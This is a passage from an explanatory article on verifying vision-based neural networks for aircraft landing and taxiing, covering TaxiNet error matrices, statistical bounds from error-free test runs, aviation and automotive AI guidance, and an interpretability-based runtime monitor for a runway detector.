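The same assumption affects a guard added to the system to check for patterns of activity inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. The guard passed 82.1 per cent of the pictures, and on those the heading was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent overall. If a picture fails the check, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row. If each picture fails independently with probability 0.179, the probability of ten failures in a row is about three in 100 million. That estimate is much too low if the cause is dim light, because the next picture will be just as dim.

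Watson and colleagues improved the model by making separate matrices for bright and dark pictures. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent in the bright set and 53.87 per cent in the dark one. They calculated the probability of straying too far from the centreline within 40 steps, assuming that the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight along it with a probability of at least 0.9, and taking the worst case for the remaining probability.

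| Light | Worst-case probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| One matrix for all the pictures | 0.307 |

The single matrix gives a figure that is ten times too high for bright light and little more than half the correct figure for darkness. It represents light that changes at random from one step to the next, which no aircraft encounters. Separate matrices solve this only for conditions that somebody has thought of. The aircraft's own shadow, which caused errors in TaxiNet in clear afternoon light, would probably be grouped into the bright set.

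Watson and colleagues derive a general bound for changes of light that come in an unknown order. If the error probability on every stretch of the route is at most ε, and each stretch leaves the aircraft well enough placed for the same limit to apply to the next, then the error probability over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 1 per cent and ten stretches, the bound is 9.6 per cent.

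Two other studies deal with errors in the matrix itself. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) argues that earlier methods only assume their models are cautious enough. It uses data to build models that are conservative with high probability, and tests them on automatic emergency braking. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) derives a safety guarantee from sample runs, then checks whether the guarantee holds in the setting where the system will operate. This check is important for all three methods because they rely on the test conditions resembling the real ones.

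### How many approaches are enough?

The zero in the heading matrix is a small example of a bigger problem. TaxiNet never reported right in 2,101 pictures taken with the aircraft heading left, so the model gives that error a probability of zero, even though a rare error could easily be absent from a sample that size.

If an error has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

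(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

For the zero in the matrix, the upper bound on the true rate is 3/2,101, or 0.14 per cent. Piazzoni and colleagues' lidar car had no near misses with the pedestrian in 500 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 0.6 per cent. For Li and colleagues' 30 safe landings, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe landings is almost 10 per cent.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Suppose a developer records 1,000 approaches of 600 frames each, and the network makes no errors. If all 600,000 frames are independent, the error rate per frame is below 5×10⁻⁶. If only the approaches are independent, the error rate per approach is below 3×10⁻³. The second figure is safer to use because errors tend to persist from frame to frame.

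Even the approaches may not be independent. If the 1,000 recordings come from only 50 combinations of airport and weather, and these combinations determine whether the network fails, the number of independent trials is closer to 50 and the bound is about 6 per cent.

Durand and colleagues' illustrative hazard table allows a runway detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. Showing by testing alone that a detector meets this limit takes about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss. The limit on a wrong latitude is once in ten million approaches, which takes about 30 million error-free approaches to show. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so 30 million approaches is about nine months of all commercial traffic.

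Any error increases the number of trials needed, because one error in n trials raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the developer retrains the network to remove the error, the earlier trials no longer count in full, because retraining can create errors elsewhere, as it did with TaxiNet. Simulation makes 30 million approaches feasible, but the bound then applies only to the simulator. It may be of little use elsewhere, since Bougacha and colleagues' detector did well in one simulator but poorly on other pictures.

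Requiring a separate result for each condition also takes much more data. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 in each of 20 combinations of light and weather takes 3,000 error-free approaches per combination, or 60,000 in all. A scene-dependent description is more useful than an average, but it divides the same data into smaller groups. The rare conditions, where errors are most likely, have the fewest examples.

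### What current guidance asks for

Aviation authorities do not rely on testing alone, even for ordinary software. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* notes that the software standard DO-178C states that testing cannot show the absence of errors. A neural network also needs other evidence to replace the usual tracing of requirements to code.

In 2024, the European regulator EASA published the second issue of its machine-learning guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the whole process of preparing data, training the network and verifying the result. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* identifies three targets for monitoring in operation: the network's input, its output, and its internal representation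 of the situation. Checks on operating conditions address the input, and protection levels address the output. Fewer methods exist for monitoring the internal representation.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write technical standards for aviation, have drafted a joint standard for equipment that uses machine learning (ARP6983 to SAE, ED-324 to EUROCAE). EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while a EUROCAE document list gave 31 December 2026. The committee has worked on the subject since 2019 and has published a statement of concerns and a taxonomy.

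The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan, not a set of technical requirements. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards, and favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is lower.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which has a lower status than a full standard. It covers both malfunctions and insufficient performance in AI systems, so it complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers have to argue that the system is safe enough, using evidence that includes how they chose and prepared their data.

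### Monitoring a network's internal features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, published in May 2026, tries to fill the gap in monitoring the internal representation. Its network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The researchers broke these descriptions down into 512 recurring features, using at most eight for any patch.

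They then separated the features into "content" and "style". The pictures came from four sources, two simulators and two satellite maps. A feature that appeared about equally often in all four counted as content, and the rest counted as style. The dividing line was the median, so half the features fell on each side. Some content features responded to runway edges and threshold markings, and some style features responded to textures typical of one source.

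About 82 per cent of the weight in the network's estimates fell on content features. A second network, trained from scratch, had a statistically indistinguishable share of 80 per cent, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. A high weight on content features therefore does not show that a network is accurate.

The monitor checks for 34 of the 512 features. The researchers tested it on pictures that contained the whole runway and on others, cut from the same scenes, that contained none of its corners. Given one picture of each kind, the monitor scores the one with the whole runway higher about 96 per cent of the time. This is a good result for such a simple check, and when the monitor rejects a picture, an engineer can see which features were missing. The test does not establish a false-alarm rate, because that depends on where the designer sets the threshold.

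The experiment also did not test whether the monitor notices misplaced corners when the runway is in view. The researchers say that errors of more than two pixels may put the aircraft's position off by hundreds of metres. The median error was 1.9 pixels, so nearly half of the test pictures may have had errors of about two pixels or more, even though they all contained a runway.

Parallel runways remain a problem too. About 64 per cent of the pictures came from airports with parallel runways, so the researchers painted a small coloured square in the corner of each of those pictures to mark which runway the network should find. The monitor looks for runway features but does not check whether they belong to the right runway. The researchers also point out that if all four sources share some peculiarity, such as clear skies, the method would treat it as content. A feature that depends on clear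 skies could then count as evidence that the network is working properly, and the mistake might not show until an approach in haze.
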